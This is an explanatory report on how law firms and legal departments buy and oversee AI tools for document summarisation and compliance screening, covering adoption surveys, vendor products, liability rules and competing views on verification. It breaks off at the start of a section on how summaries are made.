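# Lawyers as buyers of AI: document summarisation, compliance screening and the oversight of tools built by others

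## Lawyers as buyers of language tools

Language tools for lawyers are programs that process and produce legal text. They summarise a witness's testimony, compare a contract with a company's standard terms, draft a letter, or answer a question about case law. Nearly all current tools run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose language model that one company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains and other companies build products on. Few lawyers help build the model or the tool. They or their firms buy the tool, and they use it on work that clients rely on.

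A typical product involves four parties. The model provider trains the foundation model and serves it over the internet. The vendor builds a legal product around that model and sells it. A law firm or a company's legal department buys the product, and a client relies on the resulting work. Often there are more parties. The legal software company Legora sells an assistant that runs on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, according to CAIDE's *2026 May Snapshot* (2026), a catalogue of legal AI from the University of Melbourne and the Law Institute of Victoria. Ironclad, which sells contract-management software, also built its contract review on OpenAI models, according to Practice Source's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*.

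Suppose a firm uploads a client's supply agreement and asks for a summary. The model provider's servers receive the text, along with any instructions the vendor has added. The provider chose the model's training data and can retrain or retire the model, but it does not know whether this summary was good. How long it keeps the text depends on the terms. A reference page on OpenAI's current model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists a 30-day log for monitoring abuse, no training on the data unless the customer opts in, and no retention for customers whom OpenAI approves.

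The vendor writes the instructions, picks the model and decides how the product searches a document store. It can change any of these from one week to the next, but it usually cannot alter the model itself. The firm can see the agreement and the summary. It can reword the request, decide which lawyers get access and set how carefully someone checks the summary, but it rarely sees the vendor's instructions or test results. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's legal add-ons, which are open source, so a firm can read and rewrite them but not the underlying model. The client sees only the advice, but may be the only party who knows that the agreement was amended by email. The client can also refuse to let the firm upload its documents.

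So the people best placed to notice a bad summary, the lawyer and the client, have the least power over its cause.

### Two tasks and the terms that go with them

Document summarisation means producing a shorter account of one or more documents. For example, a litigator with a 300-page deposition transcript, the record of a witness's sworn answers before trial, might ask for two pages on what the witness knew about a late delivery.

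Compliance screening means checking documents, clients or transactions against a set of rules and flagging those that may break them. For example, a company's legal team might use a tool to check a supplier's non-disclosure agreement against the team's playbook, a written list of the contract terms it accepts, negotiates or refuses. If the playbook allows confidentiality duties of up to three years and the agreement sets seven, the tool flags the clause.

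A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-6 Astra's window is 1,050,000 tokens, or nearly 800,000 English words at the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens. That is about ten transcripts like the litigator's, but the documents in a large acquisition or lawsuit can run to many times that length. Products handle the excess by retrieval, in which software searches the document store for passages that look relevant and gives only those to the model. Even a very capable model will miss a clause that the search does not find.

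Buyers often confuse two common measures of error. For example, suppose a company for sale has 1,000 customer contracts, 50 of which contain a clause that lets the customer end the contract if the company changes owners. A screening tool flags 60 contracts, and 45 of those contain the clause.

- Precision is the share of what the tool flagged that is correct: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of what the tool should have flagged that it did flag: 45 of 50, or 90%.

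Checking the 15 false alarms takes somebody an afternoon. The five missed contracts could lose the buyer five customers, and a lawyer who reads only the flagged contracts will never see them. A single accuracy figure is little help here, because a useless tool that flagged nothing would still be right about 950 of the 1,000 contracts, or 95%. For a summary, precision is the share of its statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts it should include that it does include.

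### Consumers and producers

The division of lawyers into makers and users of these tools comes from an Oxford research project that finished before ChatGPT existed. *AI-assisted lawtech* (Parnham, Sako and Armour, 2021) described "lawyers as producers", who help to design, label, test and check the software, and "lawyers as consumers", who mostly use its output in their own advice. The paper drew on a survey of solicitors in England and Wales, interviews with more than 50 people at law firms, legal departments and other legal service companies, and a large set of job adverts.

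In the survey, conducted in early 2020, about half of the solicitors in the relevant analysis (163 of 327) had used at least one kind of AI tool. Legal research was the most common use at 27%, followed by due diligence (reviewing a company's papers before a deal) at 16% and sorting documents for litigation at 13%. Regulatory compliance was at 12% and contract analysis at 10%. The survey did not list summarising documents as a separate use.

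The figure of around half is less reliable than it looks. Legal Futures' *Don't believe the hype*, a news report on the same survey when it first came out, says that the researchers sent 10,000 questionnaires, got 353 complete replies and did not claim that the sample was representative. Solicitors with an interest in technology were presumably more likely to reply. At the time, the researchers called take-up "modest", and Legal Futures put the share who had used AI-backed software below 25%. That share probably differs from "around half" because of how use was counted. Average take-up across the separate uses was about 12%, while half of the respondents had tried at least one.

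Most of the law firms covered by the interviews had bought a product, sometimes with heavy customisation, or developed one jointly with a vendor. Building a tool entirely in-house was rare, and buying a software company was rarer still. Many interviewees said some version of "we don't want to be a software company". Firms that built their own tools had usually found nothing suitable on the market, or had found a vendor that would not tailor its product enough. At one top-20 UK firm, the whole development team for an in-house tool consisted of a practising lawyer and an engineer with a background in law.

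Parnham and colleagues found that AI specialists made up a fraction of 1% of the roles law firms advertised from 2014 to 2020. Firms asked for technical skills mostly in jobs for non-lawyers. The researchers inferred that most lawyers were consumers of AI, since about half were using it but firms were barely looking for lawyers who could build it. The inference is reasonable, but adverts don't show which associates learned on the job, and the data left out roles that firms filled through recruiters without advertising.

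The same study shows, however, that buying a tool in 2020 often meant helping to make it. Machine-learning tools learned from examples. A junior lawyer or paralegal tagged, say, the jurisdiction clauses in a batch of contracts, and the software then looked for similar wording in the rest. Vendors advertised their products as already trained, but a research and development specialist at one large firm told the Oxford team that none were trained well enough for live transactions. Another firm's product could initially recognise 30 clauses, and the firm had added a couple of hundred more. At a third firm, seven people, six of them lawyers, spent half their time labelling data for its vendor.

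AI use also correlated with having technical colleagues. Of the 97 solicitors in the survey who worked daily with specialists such as data scientists or project managers, 67% had used an AI tool, compared with 43% of the 230 who worked only with other lawyers and paralegals. The correlation held after the researchers controlled for seniority and training, but it may only reflect the size and wealth of the firms.

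Foundation models have since removed much of the tagging. A lawyer can now ask in plain English for every jurisdiction clause and get a usable list without labelling any examples. This makes the tools far easier to adopt, but it also lets a firm use one without its staff having done the labelling from which they used to learn where the tool went wrong. Lawyers who help produce the tools now mostly write playbooks, instructions, and test questions with known answers to check whether the playbooks and instructions work.

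### How far the tools had spread by late 2026

Nearly every law firm that answers surveys is now using or exploring generative AI tools. The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), a membership body for people who run technology in law firms, surveyed just over 500 member firms in a dozen countries for its 2026 report. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) gives the share as 94%. NetDocuments' *2026 Legal Tech Trends* lists the earlier figures as 15% in 2023, 37% in 2024 and 80% in 2025.

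The most popular product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. It led in every firm-size group that Ambrogi reported. The other leading products were Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant; CoCounsel, from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters; and Harvey, from a legal AI company of the same name founded in 2022.

| Share of firms using or exploring | All firms | Under 50 lawyers | 700 or more lawyers |
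|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude | 44% | 42% | 64% |
| CoCounsel | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Harvey | 43% | 22% | 84% |
| Legora | 16% | 6% | 47% |

Summarising long or complex documents was among the top uses, along with first drafts, legal research, and meeting notes and summaries, each reported by 73% to 79% of firms.

"Using or exploring" can mean anything from a partner's free trial of a tool to one used across the firm. The survey also counts firms, not lawyers, and 60% of the firms had fewer than 150 lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *ILTA Survey* (2024) advised caution about an earlier edition for this reason. The firms' membership of a technology association probably raises the number too.

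Only two products in the ILTA survey had been deployed to all lawyers at half or more of the firms reporting on them. These were a version of Microsoft Copilot, at 52%, and Westlaw Advantage, a Thomson Reuters research product, at 50%. The Copilot version seems to be the free one, though Ambrogi found the survey's product names hard to match with Microsoft's own. The percentages must refer only to firms that have each product, since 91% reported piloting one tool from the document-management company iManage, while only 22% of all firms named iManage among their AI tools. The 50% for Westlaw Advantage could therefore represent a small share of the profession.

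The ranking publisher Best Lawyers, which heard from 5,753 US firms, provides a better measure of how many have built these tools into their work. Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, reports that 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share was 56%, up from 23%. An overall estimate of between a quarter and a third is therefore safer than 94%, though the share is much higher among the largest firms.

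Individual lawyers have taken up AI without waiting for their firms to provide training or policies. The legal software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025, according to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). 8am (2026) reported that 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% the year before, while 54% of firms offered no AI training and 43% had no policy on its use. Some of that gap has since closed. In the Best Lawyers survey a year later, 95% of firms with 150 or more lawyers had clear policies for AI in client matters, against 26% of solo practitioners. The large firms' figure had been 19% the year before, and a change in the question or the sample may explain part of such a steep rise.

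Corporate legal departments look at least as keen on AI as law firms. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 56% of in-house lawyers used AI three or more times a week, compared with 47% of lawyers at firms. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), a survey of 300 US in-house professionals, 86% used generative AI for legal work, but only 37% used it extensively. Everlaw sells software to the people it surveyed. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026) cites a similar figure, 87% of general counsel, from a survey by the consultancy FTI and the software company Relativity, but that survey also comes from an interested party.

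### The model companies open legal shops

Until 2026, model providers were mostly suppliers that lawyers never dealt with. That year, four large AI companies launched products for lawyers under their own names. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude for Legal in May, Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI's Astra for Law in September and Microsoft's Copilot for Legal in October. Ambrogi judged that all four follow essentially the same plan. Each offers a set of ready-made legal skills and connections to the specialist products that lawyers already have.

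Anthropic has launched 12 add-ons for particular kinds of legal practice, covering both summarisation and screening, according to its *Claude per il settore legale* (2026). One reviews supplier agreements against a team's playbook and escalates problem cases with a plain-language summary. Another compares new regulations with a company's own policies and tracks the gaps. Each add-on starts with a short interview in which the user supplies the playbook and the team's tolerance for risk. OpenAI's product pairs its GPT-6 Astra model with an index of US case law, statutes and regulations, according to The News International's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law* (2026).

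Microsoft's version marks up contracts inside Word, and the company released some figures from an earlier trial. Since April, more than 1,800 users had generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about 70% of them. This shows that lawyers found most of the suggestions acceptable, but not whether the edits they kept were right. The acceptance rate also doesn't account for clauses the tool should have changed but didn't. Microsoft published no results on an independent legal benchmark.

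With these products, the company that can retrain the model now also writes the legal instructions, so a law firm can take a complaint to a single company. But the same launches also involved other vendors. OpenAI announced 26 plug-ins from legal vendors, and Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*, notes that it named only four of them (Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters) and did not answer his request for the rest. Thomson Reuters has rebuilt CoCounsel with Anthropic's software kit for agents, and Claude users can now use CoCounsel from inside Claude. A lawyer using such a combination may find it hard to tell which company's instructions shaped a given paragraph.

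It also leaves vendors buying from a competitor. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, Anthropic's associate general counsel Mark Pike called the arrangement "a better together story" and pointed to the many vendors that connect to Claude. Harvey has hedged by developing its own models. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports that the company has released Tenet, an open-weight model that it trained further, and plans to spend heavily on training more models. Harvey is a major vendor, with over 3,000 customers, including 80% of the top 100 law firms by its co-founder's count.

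A few law firms help to make AI tools as well as buy them. A&O Shearman, an international firm, developed a contract-drafting tool called ContractMatrix with Microsoft and Harvey, and in 2025 it announced a set of AI agents with Harvey that the two would sell to clients and other law firms. The Australian firm Allens is closer to a typical buyer. CAIDE records that Allens tried Harvey, Legora and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and gave CoCounsel to all its lawyers after trials with more than 60 people. Allens also has an in-house chatbot, Airlie, which runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses an OpenAI model.

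## Five views of how bought tools should be made safe

A firm that has bought a summarisation or screening tool has several ways to keep bad output from its clients. Its lawyers can check everything the tool produces. The firm can press the vendor for test results, hire people who understand models, or keep the tool off work where a mistake would be expensive. It can also use the tool more, if it concludes that the tool makes fewer mistakes than its own staff. Lawyers, judges, vendors and academics disagree about which of these to rely on.

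Many people and organisations hold more than one of the five views below. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales) until autumn 2026, has urged lawyers to embrace AI and insisted that they answer for whatever it produces. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, thinks existing professional duties are sound but wants it to be easier to prove who should pay when AI causes harm.

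### The lawyer answers for the tool

The most traditional view is that language tools change very little. A partner who signs a letter of advice answers for it even if a trainee wrote the first draft, and the same rule covers a machine's draft. In a Sydney lecture, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) said that lawyers who let false material go out under their names deserve professional sanctions, whether they, a pupil (a trainee barrister) or a language model produced it. His first rule for legal AI is that a human must check everything before anyone uses it.

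Bar associations and courts mostly agree that lawyers should understand the AI tools they use and check the output. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina all direct lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before they use it for clients. After the High Court in London dealt with false citations in the Ayinde case, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said lawyers have to check their work and make sure it is accurate, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI doesn't replace professional duty* (2025).

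Supporters see no need for new law. In *AI and lawtech*, the Law Society calls for "clarity, not deregulation", because it considers existing professional rules no barrier to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by Vos, publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, report that in July 2026 the taskforce found the established principles of contract and tort flexible enough to cover liability for AI without reform.

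Vendors like this view too, perhaps because it leaves the duty with their customers. Thomson Reuters' *From 'trust but verify' to 'do not trust until verified'* argues that existing professional rules already govern AI and that lawyers must verify its output. Alex Smith, a product director at iManage, told the journalist Joanna Goodman that the output of legal work "is owned by a human with a professional qualification", and that many people in technology forget this.

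This view has considerable merit. The client can hold one person to account, someone who knows the matter and whom a regulator can discipline. The rule can also stay the same when a vendor changes models.

A case from May 2026 seems to support this view. Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, gave the Insolvency and Companies Court in London inaccurate material from an AI tool it was piloting. Goodman called this a failure of governance, not technology. The tool had repeatedly reminded its user to check citations against authoritative sources, but the lawyers responsible for the case did not know that a junior associate had used it. If someone had looked up the citations, the firm would have corrected them before the hearing.

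The view holds only if a careful lawyer can find what is wrong. That is a fair assumption for a trainee's draft, because the partner has done the trainee's job, knows the usual mistakes and can ask how the trainee reached a conclusion. Questioning a tool is less reliable. When the judge in the Pinsent Masons case queried a citation, the associate replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate.

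Fake citations are also easy to check, since a cited rule either exists or it doesn't. David Howorth of Avvoka, which sells contract-automation software, worries more about a real and plausible clause that is wrong for the deal. Smith worries about omissions, which a lawyer can find only by going back to the source. In court, an opponent looks for mistakes, but a bad contract clause can go unnoticed until the parties fall into dispute, perhaps years later.

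Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, doubts that the profession will keep producing people who can check AI's work. Junior lawyers acquire judgment by reading 50 cases to learn which ones matter, by writing notes for a senior colleague to criticise, and by finding out during disclosure how untidily facts emerge from documents. Firms are now giving much of this work to AI. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports his warning that insisting on human checks while removing the training for them "is not a sustainable model". Sales suggested that some lawyers may have to train without AI, and that firms may need to invest far more in a small "expert cadre" who can supervise it. His proposal keeps responsibility with the lawyer, but following the traditional view would then cost firms much more than it first appears.

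The duty is also vaguer than it sounds. The Law Society (2026) announced that its March 2026 guide for solicitors treats human oversight as an ongoing requirement. Yet in *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility*, it asks for guidance on several points, including whether lawyers must always oversee AI used in legal services.

### Refusing good tools harms clients

Judges and vendors who favour wide use compare the tools with the slow, costly and imperfect human work that clients get now. In his Sydney lecture, Vos said that lawyers and judges have "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace" AI. He complained that critics gloss over what the models do well, including case summaries, chronologies and basic research that save hours of drudgery. People already accept mistakes and bias from human lawyers, and he warned against "illogically holding AI to a different standard".

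In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos (2024) told negligence barristers that he could not see clients paying armies of paralegals and junior solicitors to check the documents for a share offering when a machine could do it for nothing. By June 2026, according to the Law Gazette, he was saying that clients expected lawyers to use AI to save chargeable hours.

The title of his 2024 speech refers to the legal risk of both using AI and not using it. English law expects professionals to use reasonable skill and care, which includes following widely recognised practices. Once those practices include an AI check, a lawyer who skips it and misses something may be liable. Legal Futures' *It will soon be negligent not to use AI* reports his later prediction that this would happen soon. The taskforce's 2026 statement covers liability for failing to use AI as well as for using it badly.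 In its commentary *Old Law, New Tech*, the law firm Hausfeld expects the question of whether AI should have been used to come up more often in disputes over whether work was adequate.

The argument is most persuasive where people would otherwise read only part of the material. AI enthusiasts in law firms told Parnham and colleagues that they could now review far more documents than the small sample a human team would have read. In the earlier example of 1,000 customer contracts, the screening tool found 45 of the 50 change-of-ownership clauses. Lawyers who read a random 100 of those contracts and missed nothing would find about five. But if the lawyers would have read all 1,000 anyway, the comparison depends on how many clauses tired people miss, and the tool may or may not find more than they do.

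*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, also argues that people are fallible. It says that lawyers misstate judgments, rely on summaries without reading the full text and get sloppy under time pressure, and that the profession calls this human error. Some vendors think the market has moved past assistants that wait for a lawyer's question. Alex Fortescue-Webb of Legora told Goodman that AI agents can now carry out legal workflows from end to end, with lawyers overseeing them.

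Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, described automatic summaries as perhaps the greatest labour-saving device, but said that lawyers must still read important documents. His evidence that the tools are good is mostly his own daily use and his colleagues' experience. In one useful test, he asked a 2024 model to summarise a Supreme Court decision he knew well and found it far better than earlier models, but a lawyer who has not read a document cannot test its summary this way.

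Other senior judges differ in their enthusiasm for AI. His successor, Lord Justice Birss, promised a "cautious but positive" approach (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, calls his own approach "relatively conservative". His reasons include the models' confident tone, their tendency to change an answer when challenged, and how little users know about how they work.

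Nobody can say that refusing a tool harms clients without knowing how accurately the tool and people each do the task. In 2024, Vos said that an AI whose legal advice is 98% reliable might compete well with the best lawyers, and asked, "But how can we know?" He also did not think accuracy could be measured on a single scale. A tool that gets only two clauses in a hundred wrong could still be wrong about the two that decide the deal.

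### Vendors must disclose, accept testing and share liability

Researchers who have tried to test legal AI products doubt that an ordinary buyer can know whether those products are safe. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led test of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) concluded that vendors had overstated how well their products avoid false answers. They also made an argument about supervision that applies to summaries and compliance checks as much as to research.

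Bar associations tell lawyers to supervise AI, which requires knowing whether one tool makes more mistakes than another, what kinds of mistake to expect, what training would help people spot them, and which tasks to avoid. Magesh and colleagues found that none of the vendors' bold claims came with empirical evidence. Vendors also often left "hallucination", the usual word for false output, undefined in their marketing. The definition matters because a product can cite only real cases and still cite one that does not support the statement next to it. A lawyer who believes the product is "hallucination-free" may check only that the case exists.

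Testing a tool from outside is possible but hard. Sargeant (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of the evidence on AI in the UK justice system, that only the developer can inspect a proprietary model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data or architecture. Outsiders can still study how the model behaves, but many vendors limit who may do so, and Magesh and colleagues found the conditions of use for legal AI far more restrictive than those in other fields.

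Even people who study the legal market may never have used its leading products. In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins admit that neither had tried Harvey. The company sells to whole organisations, so an outsider cannot pay $20 for a month's use. They call this opacity "a structural feature of the enterprise sales model" and do not attribute it to secrecy. In their account, Harvey won firms' trust by investing in security, administrative controls and the separation of client matters. They quote Marc Andrusko of the investment firm a16z as saying, "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." That may well be true, and the security features are useful, but a buyer cannot learn from any of this how often a summary leaves out something important.

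The case for shared liability is based on the vendor's control over how the product works. If the law firm bears the whole loss when a search misses a clause, the vendor's main reason to fix the search is to protect its reputation, which a missed clause doesn't harm if nobody notices it. Making the vendor pay part of the loss would give it a reason to look for such failures.

The Law Society has moved some way towards this position. Jeffery said in 2026 that it needed to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay, the Law Gazette reported. According to Today's Conveyancer, he also welcomed the taskforce's view that AI has no legal personality, because that view makes solicitors and technology developers responsible for harm. He did not ask for any particular split of responsibility between them.

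The organisation's most pointed request on disclosure concerned criminal trials. Replying to a government consultation on computer evidence in 2025, it cited the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted people based on faulty computer records. It asked for assurance, regular review and disclosure of a system's technical standards and performance. The stakes are lower with a contract-review tool, but its user also relies on output from a system that somebody else built and understands better.

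All this rests on the questionable assumptions that disclosure would tell buyers something they could not find out themselves and that they would act on it. A firm can run its own trial on contracts it has already reviewed. A vendor's published error rate on standard American supply agreements may be a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on a London firm's shipping contracts. Many firms also have nobody who knows what to ask about the figures.

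### Firms need people who understand models

Some large firms have hired engineers or helped build their own tools. Kirkland & Ellis, a US firm, announced a $500 million AI strategy over several years and is working with the data company Palantir on a platform for setting up private equity funds. Fried Frank has launched its own platform for fund lawyers, and Freshfields works directly with Anthropic and Google. Goodman's account of these projects also covers Addleshaw Goddard's in-house tool, AGPT, which is a small example of how control over a tool can make it safer. AGPT has no link to the main legal databases. When a lawyer asks it a legal question, it replies that it does not have access to that information and points to the firm's research page. A firm that buys a finished product depends on the vendor to set similar limits.

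In-house specialists could help even where a firm builds no tools itself. Suppose a tool summarises a lease and leaves out a rent increase. A property lawyer who knows the lease will spot the omission and correct that summary. A specialist who understands retrieval may work out that the search skipped a scanned schedule at the back, and that the same thing will have happened in every other lease with one, which could help the firm fix hundreds of summaries.

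Smith thinks the big firms build tools to protect the specialist knowledge that sets them apart, their "secret sauce", and that they probably buy the general products as well. Their spending is therefore not evidence of a concern for safety.

Both sides can quote Parnham and colleagues. The Oxford researchers wrote that making use of a tool's output "requires only an incremental acquisition of new skills", whereas helping to design and deliver it takes a mix of disciplines. One side can take this to mean that a firm that only buys tools can do without engineers. The other can point out that the consumers in the study often had colleagues who had trained the tool and checked its results. A small extra skill may be enough for a lawyer with such colleagues, but the same can't be assumed in a firm where everyone is a consumer.

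The same paper is unclear about who should review the output. It divides a typical project into six steps, from defining the problem to advising the client. According to the text, data science is needed to select and test the model and again to review and interpret the output, but the accompanying diagram assigns review and interpretation to lawyers alone. Who reviews the output is the most important question for a buyer, because review is the one part of the job it cannot leave to the vendor. The study predates ChatGPT, and reviewing fluent summaries may require different skills.

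Fortescue-Webb told Goodman that most firms won't build a full legal platform because "the economics don't stack up". He sells the alternative, but Michael Kennedy, who leads research and development at Addleshaw Goddard and does build tools, largely agrees with him. Someone like Kennedy can easily build a copy of Legora to demonstrate inside the firm. It is much harder to make it secure, control who can see what and connect it to the firm's other systems, and few law firms have the developers to do this.

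AI coding tools have made the first version of a software product much cheaper to build. Will Chen, a former Latham & Watkins lawyer, built MikeOSS, a free platform with much of the functionality of Harvey and Legora, in two weeks. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg replied that "open source doesn't mean free", since a firm still has to pay for operation, maintenance, training and support.

Recruitment is difficult too. An innovation chief at a large firm told the Oxford researchers that young software specialists "normally don't want to join a law firm". Another interviewee said that when AI specialists first met the partners, it was as if they were all speaking Russian, but they understood each other within about 40 minutes.

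Firms can get some of the benefit more cheaply. One partner told the Oxford team that the firm was trying out different tools with each practice group because no single product seemed right for everyone. Allen & Overy, now A&O Shearman, let Harvey experiment inside the firm when Harvey was a new company, then gave the product to 3,500 lawyers. Roberts and Wilkins describe this as incubation rather than an ordinary sale. Few later customers will get the same access, and sole practitioners will get none. If safe use requires model expertise, small firms will have to share it, rent it or rely on someone else's tests.

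Lord Sales would instead spend the money on an expert cadre of lawyers with unusually deep training in law, who can tell that an answer is wrong. An engineer is more likely to know why it is wrong and where else to look for errors. A large firm can pay for both, but a firm that can afford only one has to decide which kind of error worries it more.

### Checking costs about as much as the tool saves

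Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Auckland, thinks that much of the promised saving is an illusion. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency from AI brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, so that its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a blog post on the debate, gives the idea as a formula:

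Net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) concludes that lawyers must "exhaustively verify" whatever a model produces. He points to two flaws he considers structural, which are that models do not comprehend whether a statement is true and that users cannot see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers also owe duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead the court. He names research, drafting and document review as tasks where the net value of AI will often be negligible. He argues that the more a lawyer relies on AI, the more a mistake can hurt the client and the more important it becomes to check.

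Suppose it takes six hours to read the litigator's 300-page deposition and two more to write a two-page summary. A tool produces the summary in minutes.

- The lawyer can look up each statement in the summary on the page it cites. If that takes an hour and a half, the tool has saved six and a half hours. The lawyer will find statements that the transcript does not support, but not facts that the summary left out.
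- The lawyer can read the whole transcript with the summary at hand and spend half an hour correcting it. This would also catch omissions, but it saves only an hour and a half.

Making the tool more accurate barely changes the second figure. A better summary needs fewer corrections, but a lawyer who must check the whole summary still has to read the 300-page transcript, and so saves little even with an excellent tool. The saving is large only if the lawyer may check part of the summary and trust the rest.

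Whether a lawyer may do that is partly an ethical question, and testing the software will not settle it. Yuvaraj wants lawyers to be unwilling to accept even a chance that something they write is inaccurate. Many clients would accept a small risk in return for a much lower bill, at least on routine work, and might welcome being asked.

Yuvaraj does not rule out lawyers using AI. Discussing his paper in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), Leigh Vickery of the legal services company Level Legal says verification is a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work. The burden also depends on whether the tool reports that something is present or absent. If a screening tool reports that clause 14 lets a customer leave, a lawyer can check that clause in a minute, but checking a report that no such clause exists requires reading the whole contract. Narrow use could therefore mean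 using AI to find things, but not to confirm that they are absent.

Slaw's article replies to Yuvaraj that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, summaries of disclosed documents and expert reports, so checking is an ordinary part of competent practice rather than a new burden created by AI. It argues that improving a draft that is, say, 60% good is quicker than starting from a blank page. It also criticises Yuvaraj for offering no timings of lawyers at work, and for giving only one paragraph in 28 pages to the transactional and in-house lawyers who never go to court. It objects to judging legal AI by general-purpose chatbots or by old tests of tools that have since improved.

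The point about ordinary checking is a good one, and the right figure to subtract is the extra time it takes to check a machine's work compared with a person's. If a partner would spend an hour checking either an associate's summary or the tool's, checking the tool's adds no time. But the two hours are not equivalent, because the associate has read the transcript and knows what is in it. If the partner spends the hour on the tool's summary, nobody on the team has read the whole document.

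A reader who had practised law for more than 30 years replied in the comments that checking a made-up case is unlike checking a real one, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for something that does not exist. The reader added that what AI omits is as much of a burden as what it includes. The sceptics have the stronger argument about omissions, because looking up an invented citation exposes it, but nothing on the page prompts a lawyer to look for a missing fact.

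Neither side measured how long the work takes. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes Yuvaraj's conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's net value to legal practice, but he also calls the paradox a hypothesis, which is more accurate. He drew on the Stanford test as well, which predates the current models. That does not weaken his argument about exhaustive checking, because better models do not shorten the documents.

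### The facts on which the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a client should be allowed to accept, but most of it is about five questions of fact. The table shows the answer that each view depends on.

| View | How accurate are the tools? | Do reviewers catch errors? | What can a non-expert test? | What do vendors disclose? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
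| The lawyer answers for the tool | Accurate enough to be worth correcting | Yes, if they take care | Enough to supervise | Enough to supervise | The lawyer, who can prevent it |
| Refusing good tools harms clients | At least as accurate as the people who would do the work | Often enough to keep total errors below the human level | Enough to compare the tool with staff | Makes little difference if firms can run trials | Lawyers who refuse good tools, as well as those who misuse them |
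| Vendors must disclose and share liability | Varies between products in ways buyers cannot see | Not reliably, without knowing how the tool fails | Too little | Too little | Mostly the firm, though the vendor controls the cause |
| Firms need people who understand models | Varies with set-up, which specialists can improve | More often with technical help | Too little | Too little, or too technical for lawyers alone | The firm, which makes expertise worth paying for |
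| Checking costs what the tool saves | Not accurate enough to skip checks on important work | Yes, but only by redoing much of the reading | Too little to replace checking | Too little to replace checking | The lawyer, so every mistake is expensive |

A tool's accuracy has to be measured on a particular task, counting omissions, and compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work. A tool might do better than a junior lawyer at finding termination clauses in 1,000 contracts but much worse at summarising a witness's evasive answers. In that case, those who want wide use and those who want narrow use would both be partly right.

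The question about reviewers probably matters most, because four of the five views depend on human checking. Sargeant found that policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the principal safeguard, yet none of the UK evaluations she reviewed had examined whether it works in practice. Her review covered courts, public bodies and advice services more than commercial law firms. If careful reviewers often miss errors, the traditional view loses its main protection. Yuvaraj's sums would also look less favourable, since lawyers would be paying for checks that do not work. Vos himself expects checking to weaken. He thinks a judge with 1,000 machine-made recommendations to approve will end up approving them under pressure of time and money. An associate with 1,000 flagged contracts would probably do the same.

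Testing by non-experts and disclosure by vendors can partly replace each other. If a five-lawyer firm can learn enough about a tool by spending an afternoon testing it on 30 old contracts, it has little need for the vendor's internal test results or an engineer. Otherwise, it has to get the information from someone else, and the remaining disagreement is over whether that should be the vendor, an outside tester or a specialist on the payroll.

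Who bears the loss depends on the contract as well as the general law. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability between companies in an AI supply chain, and leaves the parties free to limit what they owe. Where negligence law applies, companies that build applications may owe a duty of care if they know the context in which customers will use the applications. Developers of foundation models are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* points to areas of uncertainty that call for government action, though the taskforce may see no need for reform. Until a court resolves these uncertainties, a firm's best guide to who will pay for a missed clause is the liability cap in its contract with the vendor.

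## Document summaries: how they are made and what they leave out

A summarising tool's accuracy depends on more than its foundation model. Other programs prepare the documents for the model and arrange its output afterwards. A fact can be lost at any stage, and the summary usually reads just as smoothly without it.

### From a pile of files to two pages

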